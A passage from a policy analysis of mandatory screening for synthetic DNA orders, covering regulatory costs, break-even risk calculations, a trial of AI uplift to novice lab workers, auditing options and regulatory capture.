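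The effects on people were mixed. New scientists entered the field after 2002, though many soon left, perhaps because they were students who changed subject after their degrees. More institutions took part. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. Most of the scientists Dias and colleagues interviewed thought collaboration had increased overall, but they also found it slower and more tedious, and nearly all complained about paperwork.

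In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent of researchers in the field said they had spent research money on security upgrades. Even so, 93.4 percent of respondents to a later survey agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens.

Counting published papers misses research that was never started. *Opportunity Cost Case Studies BSAT Regulations and DURC Policies* (Berger, 2018) lists abandoned projects and lost training opportunities among the possible indirect costs of US pathogen rules. It is equally hard to measure what the rules prevented. Labs reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, and investigators confirmed one loss in 3,412 shipments, but without a similar record from earlier years, we can't tell how many thefts the rules prevented.

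### What would a screening mandate cost?

RAND Europe has estimated the cost of requiring screening for all synthetic DNA and RNA of more than 50 bases bought or sold in the EU. The study received some of its money from Sentinel Bio. These are its average yearly costs over ten years:

| Cost | € million a year |
|---|---|
| Research delayed, changed, moved abroad or given up | 310 |
| Suppliers' screening | 270 |
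| Researchers' time and paperwork | 69 |
| Enforcement by member states | 17 |
| EU administration | 1.5 |
| Total, rounded | 660 |

Public administration and enforcement make up less than 3 percent of the total cost. The true total could plausibly be anywhere from €150 million to €1.7 billion.

RAND Europe's estimate of lost research starts with the number of harmless orders that suppliers would wrongly reject. Suppliers now reject fewer than one order in 100,000, but a legal penalty would make them more cautious. Compliance staff at screening companies expected to flag between 0.5 and 4 percent of orders under a mandate and to release at least 95 percent of those after review. From these figures, it expects suppliers to reject between one and eleven harmless orders in 10,000.

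Scientists would also place about 0.6 percent fewer orders in the EU, because of higher prices, fear of the rules or a move abroad. Each lost order would cost the EU about €1,000 in the central estimate (range €100 to €3,100).

Mandates would probably make ordering DNA about 20 percent more expensive, including staff time. DNA usually makes up less than 1 percent of a research budget, so total research costs would rise by at most 0.2 percent in those cases. But costs would rise by 4 percent for a company that spends a fifth of its budget on DNA.

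These figures come from interviews and assumptions, because no EU country has tried such a mandate. They also leave out much of the long-term effect on innovation, since nobody knows what the experiment behind a lost order of, say, €1,000 might have led to.

RAND Europe still expects the benefits to be about six times the costs. Its detailed results give an average net benefit of €3.5 billion a year over ten years. Its summary gives the average as €4.6 billion, which is the figure for 2036 in the detailed results. Costs exceeded benefits in about 7 percent of the simulations.

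In the EU model, moving from a funding condition to a mandate would cost another €520 million a year and bring another €3.2 billion in benefits. The condition would stop 6 percent of attacks, while the mandate would stop 35 percent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded would use DNA from foreign suppliers.

### Small firms and clear rules

Small firms probably pay more per order, but there is little data on how much more. RAND Europe expects badly designed rules to place a heavier relative burden on them, but gives no figures.

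Mandates cost small suppliers more per order, mainly because some compliance costs are fixed. Suppose every supplier needs a compliance specialist who costs $150,000 a year. That adds $1.50 to each order at a supplier with 100,000 orders a year and $75 at one with 2,000. The $75 is about as much as the small supplier earns from the cheapest typical gene order.

Regulation can also save companies money by specifying what they must do. Franz and colleagues interviewed DNA suppliers and scientists who buy from them, and nearly all said the biggest cost of screening was uncertainty about what counts as good enough. Suppliers didn't know whether they were spending more than their competitors, and scientists couldn't predict which orders a company would flag or what documents it would ask for. People developing new screening tools said the same uncertainty made it hard to raise money.

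This is plausible, though the evidence is thin. Franz and colleagues favour a mandate and don't say how many people they interviewed. Much of the benefit could also come from a clear voluntary standard. A mandate adds the assurance that competitors have to meet the standard too.

Franz and colleagues also cite a British analysis in which each £1 spent on mandatory screening brought £3.50 in security benefits. RAND Europe adapted its model from that analysis, so the two results are not independent. If the original model overstates the danger, RAND Europe's probably does too.

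### How much risk must a rule remove to pay for itself?

Suppose a rule costs $50 million a year and a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a pandemic by

$50 million ÷ $10 trillion = 0.000005, or five in a million.

The answer rises in step with the cost of the rule and falls as the pandemic becomes more expensive.

| Change to the example | Reduction needed in the yearly chance |
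|---|---|
| None | 5 in a million |
| The rule costs $100 million | 10 in a million |
| The rule also causes $450 million of lost research | 50 in a million |
| A pandemic costs $1 trillion | 50 in a million |
| A pandemic costs $20 trillion | 2.5 in a million |

The rule can lower the chance of a pandemic by five in a million only if the chance that someone would start one with DNA from a supplier it covers is at least that high without the rule.

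| Yearly chance of such a pandemic | Share the rule must prevent |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | Cannot pay for itself |

If the rule stopped 35 percent of attacks, as in the EU mandate, it would pay for itself as long as the yearly chance of an attack was above about 1 in 70,000. If it stopped only 6 percent, the chance would have to be above about 1 in 12,000. If half the attackers it blocked later succeeded with DNA from another source, the rule would have to block twice as many to have the same benefit.

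RAND Europe did similar calculations for its own model. The model assumes about a 1 percent chance each year of an outbreak as harmful as COVID-19, then estimates how often one would start in the EU because of a DNA order. The mandate's costs would exceed its benefits if the true yearly chance were below 0.06 percent rather than 1 percent, if fewer than 20 percent of those covered complied, or if more than 11 percent of current research stopped or left the EU.

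A rule can also make pandemics worse if it slows work on vaccines and treatments. Morse discusses a warning by Casadevall and Relman that US pathogen rules might do this. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of a natural pandemic that would cost $10 trillion, for an expected loss of $100 billion a year. If the rule slowed vaccine research enough to raise that loss by just 0.05 percent, it would cost another $50 million a year. To break even, the rule would then have to reduce the yearly chance of a pandemic by ten in a million instead of five.

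No government could confirm afterwards that its rule had met the target. Reducing the annual risk by five in a million prevents one pandemic every 200,000 years on average, so a decade without an attack would not show whether the rule had worked. A rule that passes the test may also be a poor use of the money, if spending $50 million on hospital preparedness instead would reduce the expected harm by twice as much.

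### How much does AI add to the risk?

The best direct evidence comes from a trial in which AI gave beginners little measurable help in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks in a fully equipped lab, without instructions or a teacher. Three core tasks covered the main skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself.

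Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the results for each task in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids accurately | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
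| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row compares four people with five, so chance could easily explain the difference. Across all participants, the differences on individual tasks weren't statistically significant either. But among those who attended nearly every session, the AI group did significantly better at growing cells (80 percent versus 63 percent).

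The trial makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a meaningful one. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without.

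The trial could detect differences in partial progress more easily than in task completion. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them. AI therefore seems to have helped people start the tasks and get further in them, though few finished.

The participants' conversations with the models help to explain the results. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For assembling DNA, they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners had trouble noticing the errors. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video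 can show a hand movement that is hard to describe.

Some of the weakness may have come from how people used the models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of beginners who worked only on computers. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, but AI models working alone often did better still. About 90 percent of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests AI currently helps more with knowledge than with manual work.

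Hong and colleagues tested mid-2025 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4, with their safety classifiers switched off. GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the trial. The researchers warn that their results may not be a good guide to the worst case, and note that newer systems such as Biomni Lab make far fewer errors in sequence analysis, one of the models' main weaknesses in the trial. Anthropic is concerned that Claude Opus 4.8 could help people with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. This concern may also reflect progress, but Anthropic had already applied the same class of safeguards to Claude Opus 4, which participants in the trial could use. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, so the effect of these improvements on laboratory work is unknown.

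The trial also provides little evidence about trained scientists. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argues that LLMs' help to experts matters more than their help to novices and will come sooner. Experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions, so the errors that held back beginners might hinder them less. But far fewer people have that training, and many of them need less help.

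The dispute about AI affects a screening rule's break-even point less than uncertainty about the risk without AI does. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. If that applied equally to pandemics, a screening rule would need to prevent only half as large a share of them to pay for itself. Estimates of the risk without AI can easily differ by a factor of ten or more.

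DNA screening can be worthwhile even if AI adds little risk. Hong and colleagues gave their participants the DNA fragments and other materials, so their trial didn't test the barrier that screening creates. The case for mandating safeguards on AI models depends much more on how much risk AI adds, because those safeguards can remove only that added risk.

### Set a result or prescribe a method?

A mandate can specify the result suppliers must achieve or the method they must use. A **performance standard** might require a supplier to catch 98 of 100 dangerous test orders while flagging no more than one in 100 harmless orders. A **prescribed method** might require it to compare every stretch of 50 nucleotides with an official list.

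Companies can meet a performance standard with whatever technology is cheapest, and can switch when something better appears. But somebody has to design the tests and keep them secret, and a small supplier may not know how to pass them. A prescribed method gives that supplier a checklist, but the law may require old technology long after attackers have learned to evade it.

The limit on false alarms matters as much as the target for catching dangerous orders. A standard that measures only how many dangerous orders suppliers miss encourages them to flag almost everything. RAND Europe assumes that each flagged order costs €100 to investigate, though better tools could reduce this. At that cost, reviews add an average of €0.50 to every order if suppliers flag 0.5 percent of orders, and €4 if they flag 4 percent.

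A combined approach would set a performance standard and approve at least one free tool that meets it. Small suppliers could use the tool without designing their own system, and others could try to build something better. But most suppliers might adopt the same tool and miss the same threats, so testers would have to keep looking for ways around it.

### Who should test the suppliers?

Government testers don't depend on suppliers for their income and can use secret information about threats, but their capacity is limited. If an agency can test ten suppliers a month, testing 200 will take 20 months, and those at the end of the queue may be unable to sell. Provisional approval would let them sell while they wait, but would also let weak screening continue for longer.

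However, the number of suppliers is manageable. The US government itself inspects the facilities registered under its pathogen rules. There were more than 400 by the end of 2012, about twice the number of suppliers of gene-length DNA worldwide. Testing software with disguised orders takes different skills from inspecting a laboratory, so the comparison shows only that the scale is realistic.

Licensed private auditors could expand faster than a government auditor, and competition might keep their fees down. But an auditor that a supplier chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce this conflict by assigning auditors at random, retesting some of the suppliers they approve and withdrawing the licences of auditors who miss too many failures. With more auditors, more people would also know the test sequences, and an attacker could learn from a leak which disguises get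 past screening. The government could therefore run the secret tests itself and leave routine checks of records and customer procedures to private firms.

### Faster checks for trusted labs

Most flagged orders have a legitimate purpose, so faster approval for known customers could remove much of the delay. Franz and colleagues suggest giving approved screening companies secure access to the list of institutions registered to work with dangerous pathogens. Researchers at those institutions have already shown a legitimate reason for such work, so they would not have to prove it again. The proposal resembles the US airport programme that gives travellers faster security screening after they pass a background check.

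Part of the safety loss would be small, because screening doesn't reduce the risk of accidents at labs approved to handle dangerous pathogens, which can obtain the pathogens anyway. RAND Europe attributes about half of the accident risk in its model to these labs. Deliberate misuse by an insider is a bigger concern. Investigators concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters presumably came from a federal laboratory.

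Franz and colleagues would exempt these researchers from future screening, but a safer version would skip only the questions about purpose. The supplier would still check the sequence, keep a record, and confirm that the order came from the institution. The forged letterhead in 1995 shows how easily an attacker can pose as a legitimate lab if nobody confirms where an order came from. Either version would also favour large universities, while start-ups and small colleges would still have to wait. The shared credential that IFP favours would be fairer, though somebody would have to pay for the checks behind it.

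A rule can also be stricter for more dangerous sequences. The US pathogen rules of 2005 applied the same controls to every agent on the list, and an official advisory board found that this hindered research on the less dangerous ones. After a presidential order in 2010, the government chose 13 agents for the strictest controls. A screening mandate could likewise require a full investigation only for the most dangerous sequences. This would save staff time, but if a dangerous sequence were ranked too low, an attacker could order it without a full investigation.

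### Trial runs and review dates

A **test programme** would let a government try a rule on a few suppliers before applying it to all of them. For example, volunteer suppliers could screen every order under the proposed standard for six months without facing penalties. They would report how many orders they flagged, how long the reviews took and how many customers they lost, since much of the argument about competition depends on how many customers leave.

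A trial run delays protection, and its results may be too favourable. Suppliers with good systems are the most likely to volunteer, and customers may stay for six months but leave when the checks become permanent. Including a few small suppliers and paying for their time would make the results more useful. The government should also collect data before the rule begins, and from similar research that the rule doesn't cover. Without the *Klebsiella* comparison, for example, readers of the 2010 study could blame the laws for the whole increase in costs.

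Fixed review dates give officials a regular opportunity to drop requirements that are too burdensome and extend the rules to dangers that nobody foresaw. They don't guarantee quick action. The US government has to review its pathogen list at least every two years, yet it didn't add the SARS virus until 2013, about ten years after the outbreak.

Lawmakers could go further and give the rule an expiry date, after which it lapses unless they renew it. This would keep a useless rule from surviving through neglect, but a useful rule could also lapse because the legislature is busy or divided. Suppliers may put off buying a better system if the duty could end in two years. It would be less disruptive to keep the basic duty in place, update the list of dangerous sequences often, and publish a review of costs and false alarms every few years.

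### Help for small firms and the danger of capture

A government can protect small suppliers by exempting them, reducing their paperwork or subsidising their screening. An exemption costs the government nothing, but an attacker could order from an exempt company. Growing suppliers might also stay just below the size limit to keep the exemption.

Franz and colleagues favour lighter paperwork for start-ups that make specialised DNA. These companies often design orders closely with their customers, so they may already know what the DNA is for. They could document that process briefly until they grow large enough to need an automated system. But a customer who works closely with a company can still be dishonest, and a start-up that needs its first sales may be reluctant to ask questions. Start-ups should therefore have to pass the same tests as other companies, even if they have less paperwork.

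Subsidizing small suppliers would keep all suppliers under the same standard. Paying $100,000 a year to each of 100 small suppliers would cost $10 million a year and raise the break-even in the earlier example from five to six in a million. The money could go to suppliers that don't need it, so a government might limit the subsidy to the first few years or pay for shared reviewers whom small firms can consult.

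Large firms may want a mandate for less public-spirited reasons. **Regulatory capture** happens when an industry, or part of it, steers rules towards its own interests. For example, a large supplier could press for requirements that new competitors can't afford.

Franz and colleagues think compliance is unlikely to become a barrier to new competitors in DNA synthesis. About four companies control a significant part of the bulk market, where their cheaper large-scale production already keeps newcomers out more than screening costs do. Dozens of smaller companies compete on long or difficult sequences, where screening is a small part of the production cost. Free tools and a clear, uniform standard make it even harder to turn compliance into a barrier.

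This answers only the simplest version of the worry. Four large companies can agree on a lobbying position more easily than dozens of small ones. Free software doesn't help much if the rules require a permanent team of specialists or an expensive audit. Companies that sell screening tools also have a reason to favour complicated rules, because a mandate creates customers for them.

Capture can also make a rule too weak. In 2009, for example, two of the largest suppliers proposed dropping human review. If a regulator adopted a similar proposal as the uniform standard, every supplier could legally do less. Uniformity and free tools would not prevent this. Independent tests and published results would make a weak standard easier to spot. A drafting committee that includes small suppliers, academic customers and biosecurity specialists would make either kind of capture harder.
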